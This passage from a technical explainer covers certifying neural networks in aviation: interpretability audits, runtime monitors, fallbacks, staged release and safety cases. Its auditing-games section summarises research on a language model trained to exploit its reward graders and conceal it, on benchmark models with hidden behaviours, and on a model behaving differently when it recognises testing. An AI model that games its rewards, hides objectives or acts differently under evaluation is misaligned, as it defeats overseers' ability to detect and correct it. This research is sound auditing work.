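| Attribution maps (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people more cautious, but a median rating of 3 is neither approval nor rejection. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty classifier. Among people without a warning, the influential training pictures also lowered the rating of the clean classifier from 4 to 3, so some of the caution was unrelated to the fault.

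*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this. It proposes another way to measure whether explanations reveal unknown cues, and its full title claims that some may be effective. It also notes that there is no generally agreed method for comparing explanations. A developer who relies on an explanation method therefore has to show that it works on their own kind of network and fault.

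### Studying the internal computation

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what the parts of a network calculate. The two-input network from the hand proof, which adds h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), is a small example. If x₁ and x₂ are the brightness of neighbouring left and right pixels, its output is the contrast between them. A researcher might claim that h₁ handles the cases where the left pixel is brighter, and test this by fixing h₁ at zero. The output then falls from 0.5 to 0 for the input (0.8, 0.3) but stays at 0.5 for (0.3, 0.8). The claim passes this test, which it would have failed if both outputs had changed.

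In large networks, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the first network's internal values as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. They look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and give it a label such as "glider". Then they suppress or strengthen the feature and check whether the output changes as they would expect from the label.

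The rewritten values don't exactly match the originals, so the list may omit something important. The label is a guess based on the examples that activate the feature most strongly, so a feature labeled "glider" may respond to any thin white line. A panel should ask for the tests the label failed and for the drop in the first network's accuracy when it runs on the rewritten values.

### What explanations do to users

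A faithful explanation can still mislead the person who receives it. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked people to judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school entrance questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. People who saw the system's explanations were no more accurate than people who saw only its confidence, but they were more likely to accept its answer, whether right or wrong.

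People can misjudge simple models too. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who saw the workings of a model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But seeing the workings made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

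An explanation that warns of a malfunction will not increase the user's trust, as EASA points out, and it should not. Asking pilots whether they like the component, or whether it gives them confidence, is therefore the wrong way to evaluate its explanations.

The safety assessment for the traffic detector assumes that pilots spot nine in ten of the aircraft it misses. The team can test this in a flight simulator by having the detector miss one aircraft during a series of correct warnings. If 29 pilots each face one such miss and all spot the aircraft, the result supports a rate of at least 90% at 95% confidence. If several pilots don't spot it, the box may be drawing their attention away from the rest of the sky. Testing a second group without the box would show whether it is the cause.

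### Auditing games

Auditing games test whether a team of investigators can find a hidden fault. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the programs that rate its answers during training, and to conceal that it did so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

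The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found its hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only question the model and read its answers, did not. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but they also used probing questions and searched the training data, so the result is better evidence for giving auditors access to weights and training data than for any single interpretability method. The sample is also small. Three successes in three attempts show only that the success rate is at least 37%, at 95% confidence.

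*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger test, with 56 language models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. An automated investigator searched for the behaviours with different sets of tools. Tools for looking inside the models sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only sent varied questions and collected the answers. Some tools that worked well by themselves didn't help the investigator find the behaviours. A gate should therefore test the reviewers and their tools together.

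Developers already use internal evidence to make decisions about real products. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic looked for features inside the model linked to recognising when it was being tested. When researchers suppressed some of these features, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Ordinary tests could not have revealed this, because they measure only the model's behaviour while those features are active.

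These games used language models, which answer questions in words. The traffic detector can't do that, but its team can use the same design by hiding faults in networks and asking independent reviewers to find them.

### A pass mark based on planted faults

Suppose one group of engineers trains 20 faulty versions of the traffic detector's network. Some respond to trails, some to a speck of dust on the lens, and others ignore aircraft below the horizon. Reviewers who don't know about the faults examine the networks and find all 20. If the results are independent, the failure-free formula gives the lowest detection rate r that this supports at 95% confidence:

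r = 0.05^(1/20) = 0.86

A perfect score on 20 faults therefore supports a detection rate of only 86%. Other results give:

| Faults found | Detection rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
| 19 of 20 | 78% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |
| 299 of 299 | 99% |

These rates apply only to faults like the planted ones. If the 20 faults are five each of four kinds, the result supports a rate of only 55% for any one kind. The hospital tag and the blurred background had very different results in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, so the team shouldn't assume that success with dust on the lens carries over to haze. Networks with the same fault and different random seeds are also related tests, like neighbouring video frames. The rates don't cover undetectable backdoors either, because a supplier who can plant one won't choose a fault from the developer's list.

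Reviewers could find every fault by calling every network faulty, so the trial also needs clean networks. If the reviewers clear all of 20 clean ones, the false-alarm rate is at most 14% at 95% confidence. Suppose the true rates are at these two limits, and 100 of every 1,000 networks that reach the gate are faulty:

| | Reviewers raise an alarm | Reviewers clear the network | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
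| Faulty | 86 | 14 | 100 |
| Clean | 126 | 774 | 900 |
| **Total** | **212** | **788** | **1,000** |

Only 41% of the alarms are real, and 1.8% of the networks that pass are faulty. Before anyone rejects a network because of an alarm, the suspected cue should be tested directly, for example by editing pictures to add or remove it. If a reviewer has found the right cue, this test can usually prove that the network uses it. Interpretability methods are useful for finding cues to test, even if the map or label that prompted the search was unreliable.

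For the traffic detector, the developer could set these conditions before the trial:

- The engineers who plant the faults take no part in the search, and the reviewers don't know how many networks are faulty.
- Each faulty network passes the ordinary test, since a fault that lowers the test score needs no special method.
- A direct test confirms each fault, for example by showing that the cue changes the output in more than 85% of pictures.
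- The reviewers must name the cue in writing. "Something is wrong with this network" doesn't count.
- They pass if they find all 20 faults and raise no false alarm on the 20 clean networks.

These conditions are strict. Reviewers who find 95% of faults have only a 36% chance of finding all 20, even before counting false alarms. The developer can plant more faults so that the test can allow some misses, but each fault requires another network. Forty training runs may be practical for a network with five million weights. For a very large model, the team would probably have to modify copies of one finished network, and faults added after training may be easier to find than those that arise during it.

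The trial tests the reviewers and their methods, not the product. Once they pass, the same reviewers must examine the product's network with the same tools and for the same amount of time. If they spent two days on each test network, the 86% doesn't apply to a two-hour examination of the product.

### How much understanding to demand

Rudin would require a readable model for high-stakes decisions whenever one can do the job. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that the most capable models will be large networks, but considers it basically unacceptable for humanity not to understand how they work as they become central to the economy and security. He wants tools that, like a medical scan, could reveal most of a model's problems. His company sells such models and researches such tools, so he has an interest in the approach but also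 unusual access to the evidence.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that interpretability tools are worth having as one layer of protection among several. He doubts they will provide high reliability on their own, because they leave parts of a network unexplained and researchers can't be sure they have found everything. The planted-fault calculation supports this doubt, since no practical number of successes would rule out a kind of fault that nobody planted.

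Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reject explanations of individual decisions as a safeguard in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). A heat map may highlight part of a lung without showing what the network detected there, and the doctor then assumes it was what a doctor would look for. They prefer thorough validation on patients from different places, but still think explanation methods can help developers find faults and audit models.

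Nobody can establish by testing that a model is perfect. That is a problem for the stronger form of this view that *Explainable AI* (2026) considers, in which a perfect model would need no explanation because it would never fail. The paper compares interpretability to inspecting a structure, which can show why the structure holds up as well as that it has held up so far. If every aircraft in one region left a trail, validation on pictures from that region would not reveal that the traffic detector depends on trails.

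EASA treats assurance of the data and training as a prerequisite for explainability, which is impractical without confidence in the system's performance. It also asks for explainability at every AI level, and expects the demands on developers to depend mainly on how critical the application is.

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as whether a defendant is entitled to reasons even when the prediction is accurate, but experiments could settle much of it. If a readable model misses no more aircraft than the network on the same unseen encounters, Rudin's argument is hard to reject. If testing on pictures from new regions and cameras reveals every planted fault, Ghassemi and colleagues are right that validation is enough for faults of that kind.

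To test whether interpretability tools help reviewers find faults that survive validation, the developer could take 40 networks with one such fault each, divide them at random between two equally skilled groups of reviewers, and give only one group the tools. Suppose the group with tools finds 18 of its 20 faults and the other finds 12. If the tools made no difference, a gap at least that large in their favour would arise by chance about 3% of the time. That result would justify requiring the tools at the gate, though the two missed faults would support Nanda's view that the tools are not enough on their own.

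Few developers have such results. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of mechanisms such as audit logs and governance gates. Many of the studies proposed a design or prototype, but fewer evaluated one in realistic production. Until a developer has run the comparison on its own kind of network, a panel has little basis for accepting an interpretability result as a reason to require fewer test encounters.

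## Monitors, fallbacks and trial operation

Tests, proofs and interpretability methods all leave some of a network's behaviour unexamined. An authority may still approve the system if its other parts keep it safe when the network is wrong. Collins Aerospace's 2020 slides, *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems*, describe a design in which the learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture around it prevents that behaviour from affecting safety.

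### Switching to a simpler function

The usual design is Simplex, which *GURU* (2026) credits to a 2001 paper by Sha. Engineers pair a high-performance function they can't fully verify with a simple one they can, and the simple one takes over when the first is about to cause harm. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), one school of thought focuses most of the verification work on the monitor, the switching logic and the fallback.

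The standards body ASTM International adapted this design for drones in ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which may also suit parts of crewed aircraft. It works as follows:

1. An input manager checks incoming data. For example, it rejects a compass heading of 400 degrees.
2. The unverified function, which may be a neural network, calculates its output.
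3. A safety monitor compares that output, or the aircraft's behaviour, with a threshold.
4. If either crosses the threshold, the monitor orders a switch to use the output of a verified recovery function instead.
5. The monitor may return control once the unverified function behaves acceptably again.

One of ASTM's examples is the ground-collision system on US Air Force F-16s. The unverified function is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, an autopilot pulls it up and then returns control to the pilot.

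The threshold has to leave enough time for the recovery. Suppose an aircraft must stay 50 metres above the ground, is descending at 20 metres per second and loses 100 metres while pulling up. If the monitor and switch together take one second, the aircraft descends another 20 metres, so the threshold must be at least 170 metres. A higher threshold adds safety but causes more unnecessary takeovers.

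The more harm the unverified function could do, the more rigorously ASTM expects engineers to develop the monitor, switch and fallback. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) shows that checks during operation can remove the need to verify the fallback in advance. In one case study, the design provably prevents collisions between F-16s, even though the neural networks steering them sometimes give unsafe commands.

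EASA allows a monitor to make up for gaps in explainability and in the evidence about data and training, but not for gaps in the safety assessment or security. ASTM also tells designers not to use a monitor as a substitute for designing the unverified function well.

### When no safe fallback exists

The design protects an aircraft only where at least one monitor can detect the problem and at least one fallback can fix it. In a narrow valley, for example, the monitor may correctly predict a crash when there is no longer room to pull up. ASTM requires designers to work out the conditions in which both detection and recovery are possible, and to keep the system within them.

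The autonomous version of the traffic detector may have no safe fallback. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, and if its camera fails, any turn could take it towards an aircraft it can't detect. The aeroplane would need another way to detect traffic, or an operating area that other aircraft can't enter.

Monitoring is also harder for this product than for the F-16. The F-16's ground-collision system can compare the aircraft's position with a terrain map, whatever the pilot does. A monitor could catch a missed aircraft directly only by detecting it, which is the network's own task. The network's output is the same for a missed aircraft as for an empty sky, so the monitor may have to judge whether conditions are good enough for the network to be reliable.

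### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing:

- **An operating-domain monitor** uses other sensors to check that the aircraft's position and angle are within stated limits.
- **An out-of-distribution monitor** rejects pictures that differ too much from the training data in brightness, colour strength, amount of edges or entropy, a measure of how varied the pixels are.
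- **A model-scope monitor** compares the network's internal values with those it had when it found runways correctly in training.

Each monitor was scored on the errors it caught, the errors it missed and the correct results it rejected. The test used 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The network was wrong on about 20% of the pictures by a strict standard for placing the box around the runway. The table gives the results per 1,000 pictures, and an added column shows how many errors would be caught by rejecting the same number of pictures at random.

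| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors let through | Correct results rejected | Errors caught at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 0 |
| Operating domain | 46 | 156 | 159 | 41 |
| Out of distribution | 41 | 161 | 150 | 39 |
| Model scope | 40 | 162 | 66 | 21 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 82 |

The operating-domain and out-of-distribution monitors did little better than chance, while the model-scope monitor caught about twice as many errors as chance would. Together, the three caught about half the errors but unnecessarily rejected 31% of all pictures. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors make a system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

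They then added noise, blur, fog or extra brightness to the pictures. With the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of pictures. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected every picture, which is safe but leaves no working system. The model-scope monitor caught only 6% of the errors, compared with 20% on the original pictures. It relies on the network's internal values, and the noise had disturbed those too. On pictures with a medium "frosted" blur, however, the out-of-distribution monitor caught only 16% of errors.

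Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested three standard out-of-distribution monitors on a network that finds people in photographs. They set the monitors to reject about 5% of the pictures in which the network had found everyone. The network found 64.3% of people without a monitor and only about 65% in the pictures that the monitors accepted, so the monitors hardly helped.

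The paper's own monitor learns from examples of people the network missed. It compares the network's internal values with those of a second, general-purpose vision network and raises an alarm when the two disagree. The monitor increased the share of people found in the pictures it accepted to 84.5%, but the share was only 71.4% in rain, snow and fog, and 19.3% in cartoons.

A monitor that learns from data is also hard to certify, because ASTM requires verified monitors and this kind has many of the same verification problems as the network it checks. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers can verify monitors that check fixed rules, such as a height limit.

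### The traffic detector's monitor

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) observes that most research on these monitors looks at how unfamiliar data affect the learned component, not the whole system. The effect on the whole system is easy to calculate for the traffic detector.

Suppose 2% of encounters fall outside the operating domain, perhaps because the pilot keeps flying into thickening haze, and the network misses 20% of those and 0.1% of the rest. When the monitor catches a miss in time, the pilot gets a notice, so the miss is no longer silent.

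| Monitor | Silent misses inside the domain, per 1,000 encounters | Silent misses outside it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 4.00 | 4.98 |
| Catches 90% of outside misses | 0.98 | 0.40 | 1.38 |
| Catches 60% of outside misses | 0.98 | 1.60 | 2.58 |

The limit for the whole system is 2, so the detector passes with the 90% monitor and fails with the 60% one. The monitor has to catch at least 74.5% of the outside misses, and more to allow for a dirty lens or a failed loudspeaker.

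The same monitor can score 90% on one test and 60% on another. Suppose the team tests it on 1,000 encounters outside the domain, with these results:

| | Network misses the aircraft | Network detects the aircraft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor gives a notice | 120 | 780 | 900 |
| Monitor gives no notice | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| **Total** | **200** | **800** | **1,000** |

The monitor recognises 90% of the encounters as outside the domain but catches only 60% of the network's 200 misses, because it tends to fail on the same pictures as the network. If the failures were unrelated, it would catch 180. A reviewer should therefore ask how many of the network's misses the monitor caught. By the failure-free formula, catching 29 out of 29 misses supports a catch rate of 90%, and the team would need about 145 encounters outside the domain to collect 29 misses.

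### Two networks with the same weakness

The developer could add a second network and sound the tone if either one detects an aircraft. If each misses a share p of encounters, and r is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

p² + r × p(1 − p)

If each network misses 1 in 1,000 encounters and their misses are uncorrelated, both fail in one encounter in a million. With a correlation of 0.1, both fail in about 1 in 10,000, or about a hundred times as often. With a correlation of 1, the networks always fail together, so the second adds no protection.

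Running identical copies of a network gives no protection against its mistakes, because every copy has the same faults. *GURU* cites the nuclear industry, where the main concern about shared failures in digital control systems is software faults common to every copy. The established defence there is to use different designs. But the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment still shared failures, and networks trained on the same pictures may too.

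A different kind of sensor would help more. Many aircraft broadcast their position by radio, and haze doesn't affect a radio receiver. The receiver would miss aircraft that don't broadcast, but the camera might detect them. Similarly, a clock and an altimeter can check the daylight and height limits without the camera. To claim a benefit from any of these devices, the team has to count how often that device and the camera fail in the same encounters.

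### The pilot as fallback

ASTM allows a person to act as the recovery function, and the advisory traffic detector relies on the pilot for this. When the monitor gives a notice, the pilot has to search the sky without help.

The 15 seconds allowed for the pilot to respond were based on an alert with a tone and a symbol showing where to look. A notice doesn't show where to look, so the search is harder. If the monitor also takes 3 seconds to recognise haze, an aircraft that was 1,500 metres away will be 1,200 metres away by then, and the pilot will have 12 seconds left to search.

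The notice also helps only if it makes pilots search better. With the 90% monitor, the network misses 4.98 aircraft per 1,000 encounters, 3.6 of them with a notice. If pilots spot nine in ten missed aircraft with or without a notice, about 0.5 per 1,000 encounters go unseen, or one every 20,000 flight hours. That is the same rate as without a monitor, even though the detector now meets its limit for silent misses. If the notice helps pilots spot 98% of the missed aircraft it covers, the unseen aircraft fall to 0.21 per 1,000 encounters, or one every 48,000 hours.

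The team can measure this in a flight simulator by giving notices at unexpected moments and recording how long pilots take to find the other aircraft. The trial should include people who have used the detector for months, because EASA expects users to rely more on AI systems as the systems become more reliable, without fully understanding their limits. EASA also warns of errors of omission, in which a person skips a task, such as scanning the sky, because they think the system is doing it.

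Pilots would also learn to ignore the notice if the monitor rejected as many good pictures as the three runway monitors did together, because the notice would then be on without good reason for about a third of the flight.

### Shadow operation and staged release

Shadow operation on customers' aeroplanes, with the detector's display and loudspeaker off, lets the team find unexpected conditions without exposing pilots to wrong warnings.

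To count misses, the team needs a separate record of the traffic, such as radio position broadcasts. Aircraft that don't broadcast will be missing from that record, so the team also needs staged encounters and people to check samples of the pictures. Pilots receive no warnings during shadow operation, so the team needs a limited release, with a small number of users and close supervision, to learn how pilots respond to them.

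The following plan is invented, like the detector. Each stage has conditions for starting and stopping, which the team sets in advance.

| Stage | Start when | Scale | Stop when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | The detector has passed gate 7 | 100 aeroplanes, with no output to pilots | The records reveal a hazard missing from the safety assessment |
| Limited release | All evidence supports at most 2 silent misses per 1,000 encounters, and the authority has approved the trial | 50 aeroplanes in one region, with trained pilots | A near collision involves a missed or false warning, or there are 6 silent misses within 1,000 encounters |
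| Expansion | The limited release has completed 1,000 encounters, and pilots respond to notices as well as they did in the simulator | 500 aeroplanes, adding one region at a time | The same events occur, counted separately for each region |
| Full use | Every region has completed 1,000 encounters, and the authority has approved full use | All customers | Results exceed the limits at gate 9 |

Supporting the limit at 95% confidence would take 1,500 encounters without a silent miss. The 100 aeroplanes in shadow operation, each flying 200 hours a year, would collect that many encounters in about nine months. But a detector with 1.38 silent misses per 1,000 encounters has only a 13% chance of passing this test, so the team should plan a longer one that allows some misses.

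The stopping rule also balances the risk of stopping an acceptable detector against the risk of continuing with a bad one. The chance of reaching 6 silent misses within 1,000 encounters is about 2% if the detector is exactly at its limit of 2 per 1,000, and 93% if its true rate is 10 per 1,000. After a stop, the detector should go back to shadow operation until the team has found and fixed the cause.

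### Estimating performance by situation

To find weak spots in the results of a trial, the team could use CUBICS, the August 2026 method from Herd and colleagues. It divides the operating domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keeps a separate count for each. With r successes and s failures, the standard settings give:

estimated success rate = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

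With no data, the estimate is 50% and the uncertainty is 1. If the system is 80% sure that it was raining, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. CUBICS then combines the estimates according to how often each situation occurs.

In a simulation of 5,000 operating cycles with eight situations, the estimates approached the true rates, and rare situations kept a higher uncertainty. Herd and colleagues then applied the method to a network that finds people in street pictures:

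| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The overall figure does not show how poor the result was in fog. Combining the separate estimates gave the same 65.3% but about 21 times the uncertainty, because this method accounts for how little data some situations have.

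Herd and colleagues treat fog at dawn or dusk as a case for more testing before deployment. The network found only 5 of 22 people in those conditions, which also suggests a real weakness. If it were as good there as on clear days, it would find 5 or fewer less than once in 10,000 trials, although the odds are less extreme if many of the people were in the same few pictures.

The method depends on recording the situation correctly. When Herd and colleagues deliberately recorded some clear-day results as fog results, the estimate for fog rose. The method also can't account for a situation that nobody listed, and the number of situations multiplies with each added condition. The street pictures came from a labelled public collection, not from vehicles in shadow operation, so the evaluation didn't test how well a team can find misses in the field.

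A developer could also mistake the estimate for a demonstrated limit. After 998 encounters without a miss, the formula estimates the traffic detector's miss rate at 1 in 1,000, but the same model gives only a 63% probability that the true rate is that low. A reviewer should therefore ask for both the estimate and the limit supported at 95% confidence in each situation.

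## The safety case and the independent review

By gate 8, the traffic detector's developer has test results, proofs, training records and logs from shadow operation. Someone still has to explain why this evidence shows that the detector is safe enough to use, and someone else has to look for flaws in that explanation, called a safety case. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, use a common definition of the term: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment.

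### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the network misses at most 1 encounter in 1,000 inside its operating domain". Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as the log of a test in which the network missed 1 of 4,740 staged encounters. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Here, it is that a network with a miss rate above 1 in 1,000 would have at most a 5% chance of missing so few encounters in the test.

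An assumption is something the argument relies on but does not establish, for example that the encounters are independent tests. A defeater is a reason the argument may fail. It may contradict the claim (a customer's recordings show a string of misses), undermine the evidence (the log belongs to an older version of the network) or challenge the reasoning that connects them.

Suppose the reviewer notices that the test aeroplanes flew three encounters per flight, and estimates that results from the same flight have a correlation of 0.1. By the formula for related tests, the 4,740 encounters count as only 3,950 independent ones (4,740/1.2). One miss in 3,950 independent tests supports a limit of 1.2 misses per 1,000, so the evidence no longer supports the claim. The developer can either fly another 948 encounters without a further miss, for a total of 5,688, or weaken the claim and show that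 the rest of the system can tolerate the higher miss rate. The developer can work out how much more testing is needed because the reviewer estimated the correlation instead of only remarking that the test seemed too small.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS, developed at the University of York, is a method for building the safety case alongside the learned component. It has six stages.

| Stage | What the team does | What it delivers |
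|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Works out which of the system's safety requirements the component must help to meet | Safety requirements for the component |
| 2. Safety requirements | Translates them into measurable requirements for the model, then checks the translation by expert review or simulation | Requirements for performance and robustness, with the results of the check |
| 3. Data | Specifies how relevant, complete, accurate and balanced the data must be, then collects them | Three data sets, a log of decisions and a check of each set |
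| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models and chooses one | The model, a development log and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Tests the model independently of its developers, proves properties of it, or both | Results for every safety requirement, and a log of how the team kept the data hidden |
| 6. Deployment | Installs the model and tests the system in realistic scenarios | Integration results and a log of errors that the system must tolerate |

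Each stage also produces part of the safety case. Hawkins and colleagues provide an outline argument for each stage, and the team fills in its own claims and evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to emergency braking for pedestrians, counts 34 items of evidence. The team may go through the stages several times. If verification reveals misses in haze, for example, it may have to return to the data or even to the requirements.

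For the traffic detector, stage 1 might require that the pilot gets a warning while the other aircraft is at least 1,500 metres away. Stage 2 would then require the network to mark the aircraft before it comes within 1,550 metres. Interpretability counts as a safety requirement only if the team can link it to a safety outcome, which is also a sensible rule for the interpretability gate.

The data stage covers the balance and labelling of the training data as well as its size. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for detecting kidney failure that hospitals would use for both men and women, although 93.6% of its training data came from men. A requirement for balance would have exposed the problem before training. They also cite a study in which a model for reading eye scans made 30% fewer errors after the three specialists who labelled the scans settled their disagreements by discussion instead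 of majority vote.

AMLAS is stricter than a simple three-way split of the data, because the people who collect the verification data are supposed to look for realistic ways to break the model, and the developers must not see what they collect. If the developers learned that the network had missed a glider above a particular lake, they could add that picture to the training set. The network would then pass the test but might still miss other gliders above other lakes. How separate development and verification must be depends on the possible harm. They may need different data, teams or organisations.

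The method covers only the learned component. It records as an assumption that the system's safety requirements are correct, which the safety case for the whole system must prove. It also does not specify how much risk is acceptable, so a team that completes all six stages must still justify its limit of 1 miss in 1,000.

### A short safety case for the traffic detector

Different claims need different kinds of evidence. Tan separates four kinds: mathematical proof, measurement (with its statistical uncertainty), engineering judgement supported by evidence such as reviews, and decisions by people with the authority to make them. Tan devised the scheme for engineers who use AI in their own work, but it also suits learned components, because labelling evidence by kind makes it harder to present a manager's approval as a test result.

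In this invented case, the top claim is that the traffic detector silently misses at most 2 encounters in 1,000 in its intended use, and that this is safe enough for an advisory system. Five claims support it.

| Claim | Kind of evidence | Evidence | Assumption | Defeater to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The software sounds the tone within half a second of every mark, unless the pilot has muted it | Proof | Proof about the tone software | The flight computer is as fast as the proof assumes | The proof starts the clock too late |
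| B. The network misses at most 1 encounter in 1,000 inside its domain | Measurement | 1 miss in 5,688 staged encounters | The staged encounters resemble those in service | The test included too few gliders |
| C. The monitor catches at least 90% of the network's misses outside the domain | Measurement | 29 of 29 misses caught | At most 2% of encounters fall outside the domain | Pilots fly into haze more often than that |
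| D. The list of operating conditions omits nothing important | Engineering judgement | Reviews by pilots and engineers, notes from test flights | The reviewers know the flying conditions | A scratched lens, which nobody listed |
| E. Two silent misses per 1,000 encounters is an acceptable risk | Organisational decision | Signed decision by the head of safety, with the authority's agreement | Pilots spot nine in ten of the aircraft it misses | Pilots who trust the tone look out less |

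The reviewer should check that the claims together keep silent misses within the limit of 2 per 1,000 encounters. Claims B and C allow 1.38, the total already calculated for the 90% monitor, which leaves 0.62 for a dirty lens, a dead loudspeaker and other faults. If a share x of encounters falls outside the domain, where the network misses 20%, the network and monitor together allow 1 + 19x silent misses per 1,000. This exceeds the limit when x is above 5.3%, even if the lens and loudspeaker never fail. Customers' flight records can show how close x is to 5.3%.

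Claims B and C each have 95% confidence, but the confidence in both together could be as low as 90%, because each method has up to a 5% chance of producing a limit that is too favourable. To have at least 95% confidence in both, the team could require 97.5% for each. The monitor would then have to catch 36 misses out of 36 instead of 29 out of 29.

Even the proof depends on judgement. Suppose the mathematical version of claim A measures the delay from when the tone software reads the mark, but marks can first wait 0.2 seconds in a queue. The proof would be correct, but the tone could still come 0.7 seconds after the network marks the aircraft. Tan therefore treats a checker's soundness separately from whether the formula captures the real requirement.

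In Tan's terms, only a proof "discharges" an obligation. Other evidence can satisfy one, but the team has to record what that evidence is. A part of the work is "ready" only when every obligation has evidence of an adequate kind. If the team supported claim B with a signature instead of a test, the safety case would not be ready, however senior the person who signed. A signature is appropriate for claim E because someone has to accept the risk, but it shows only who accepted it, not whether they were right.

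### A real trial: ADIMA

Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, in *ML meets aerospace* (2024), built an argument of this kind for ADIMA, a system that identifies which lamp is connected to an aircraft's electronics. LEDs of different colours need different voltages to carry the same current. ADIMA measures the lamp's voltage-current curve and passes it to two small neural networks. One is an autoencoder, which compresses the curve and tries to reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar device. The other network classifies the LED as red, green, blue or yellow. The system could serve cabin lights at level D or emergency lights at level A.

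The argument used the overarching properties, three high-level conditions developed by a working group with NASA and the FAA:

- **Intent:** the defined behaviour is what people actually want.
- **Correctness:** the product behaves as defined under foreseeable conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the product beyond the defined behaviour has no unacceptable effect.

The applicant breaks each property down into smaller claims until evidence can support them directly.

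The colour network classified every training and validation curve correctly, but it also labelled every motor and empty socket as an LED, mostly with 100% confidence. The autoencoder correctly rejected the motors and empty sockets, so the design depended on it. But the test data collected at different temperatures included a green LED of another type that behaved electrically like a blue one, and the autoencoder accepted it. A better autoencoder might not help, because the measured curve may not contain enough information to tell the two apart.

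The written argument exposed gaps that the tests could not fill. Luettig and colleagues marked these as defeaters:

- Nobody could show that the list of operating conditions was complete, or that the data represented all of them.
- It was unclear which training settings and analyses a reviewer needed to judge the model.
- No guideline explained how to list all the unfamiliar devices and situations that the system should reject.
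- No accepted measure could show when the team had tested enough.
- The team couldn't be sure that it had found every source of unintended behaviour.

A reviewer could raise further problems from the published details. The team recorded 20 curves from each of 80 LEDs and randomly assigned a fifth of the data to validation. If it split the data by curve, about 79 of the 80 LEDs would have had curves in both the training and validation sets, the same kind of leakage as splitting neighbouring video frames between the sets. The team also trained the colour network until its validation accuracy reached 100%, so the perfect score was the condition for stopping and not an independent result. The argument requires 100% accuracy to within one in a million, but even 1,600 independent tests without an error would support only an upper limit of about 2 errors in 1,000. One claim also gives the autoencoder's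 rate of missed anomalies as "x" instead of a number.

Luettig and colleagues acknowledge that their organisation could not meet EASA's independence requirements for the higher assurance levels. Different people collected the training data, the test data and the data on temperature and cable length, but the person who collected the test data also did the analysis and wrote the implementation.

They also compared ADIMA's development with EASA's objectives. EASA's list was familiar to people who know DO-178C, but many of its objectives assume that a pilot uses the system, and no pilot uses ADIMA. The overarching properties let an applicant choose evidence that fits the product, but the authority must first agree to the method, which can make certification more complicated.

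### Safety cases for systems that keep changing

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies to examine how people write safety cases for AI in general, and sorts the claims, arguments and evidence into types. Traditional safety cases assume that engineers specify what a system does and then freeze it. With a modern AI system, developers may discover some abilities only after training, and an outside supplier may change the model without notice. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to state the conditions under which it holds, and each safety case to state which changes require new evidence.

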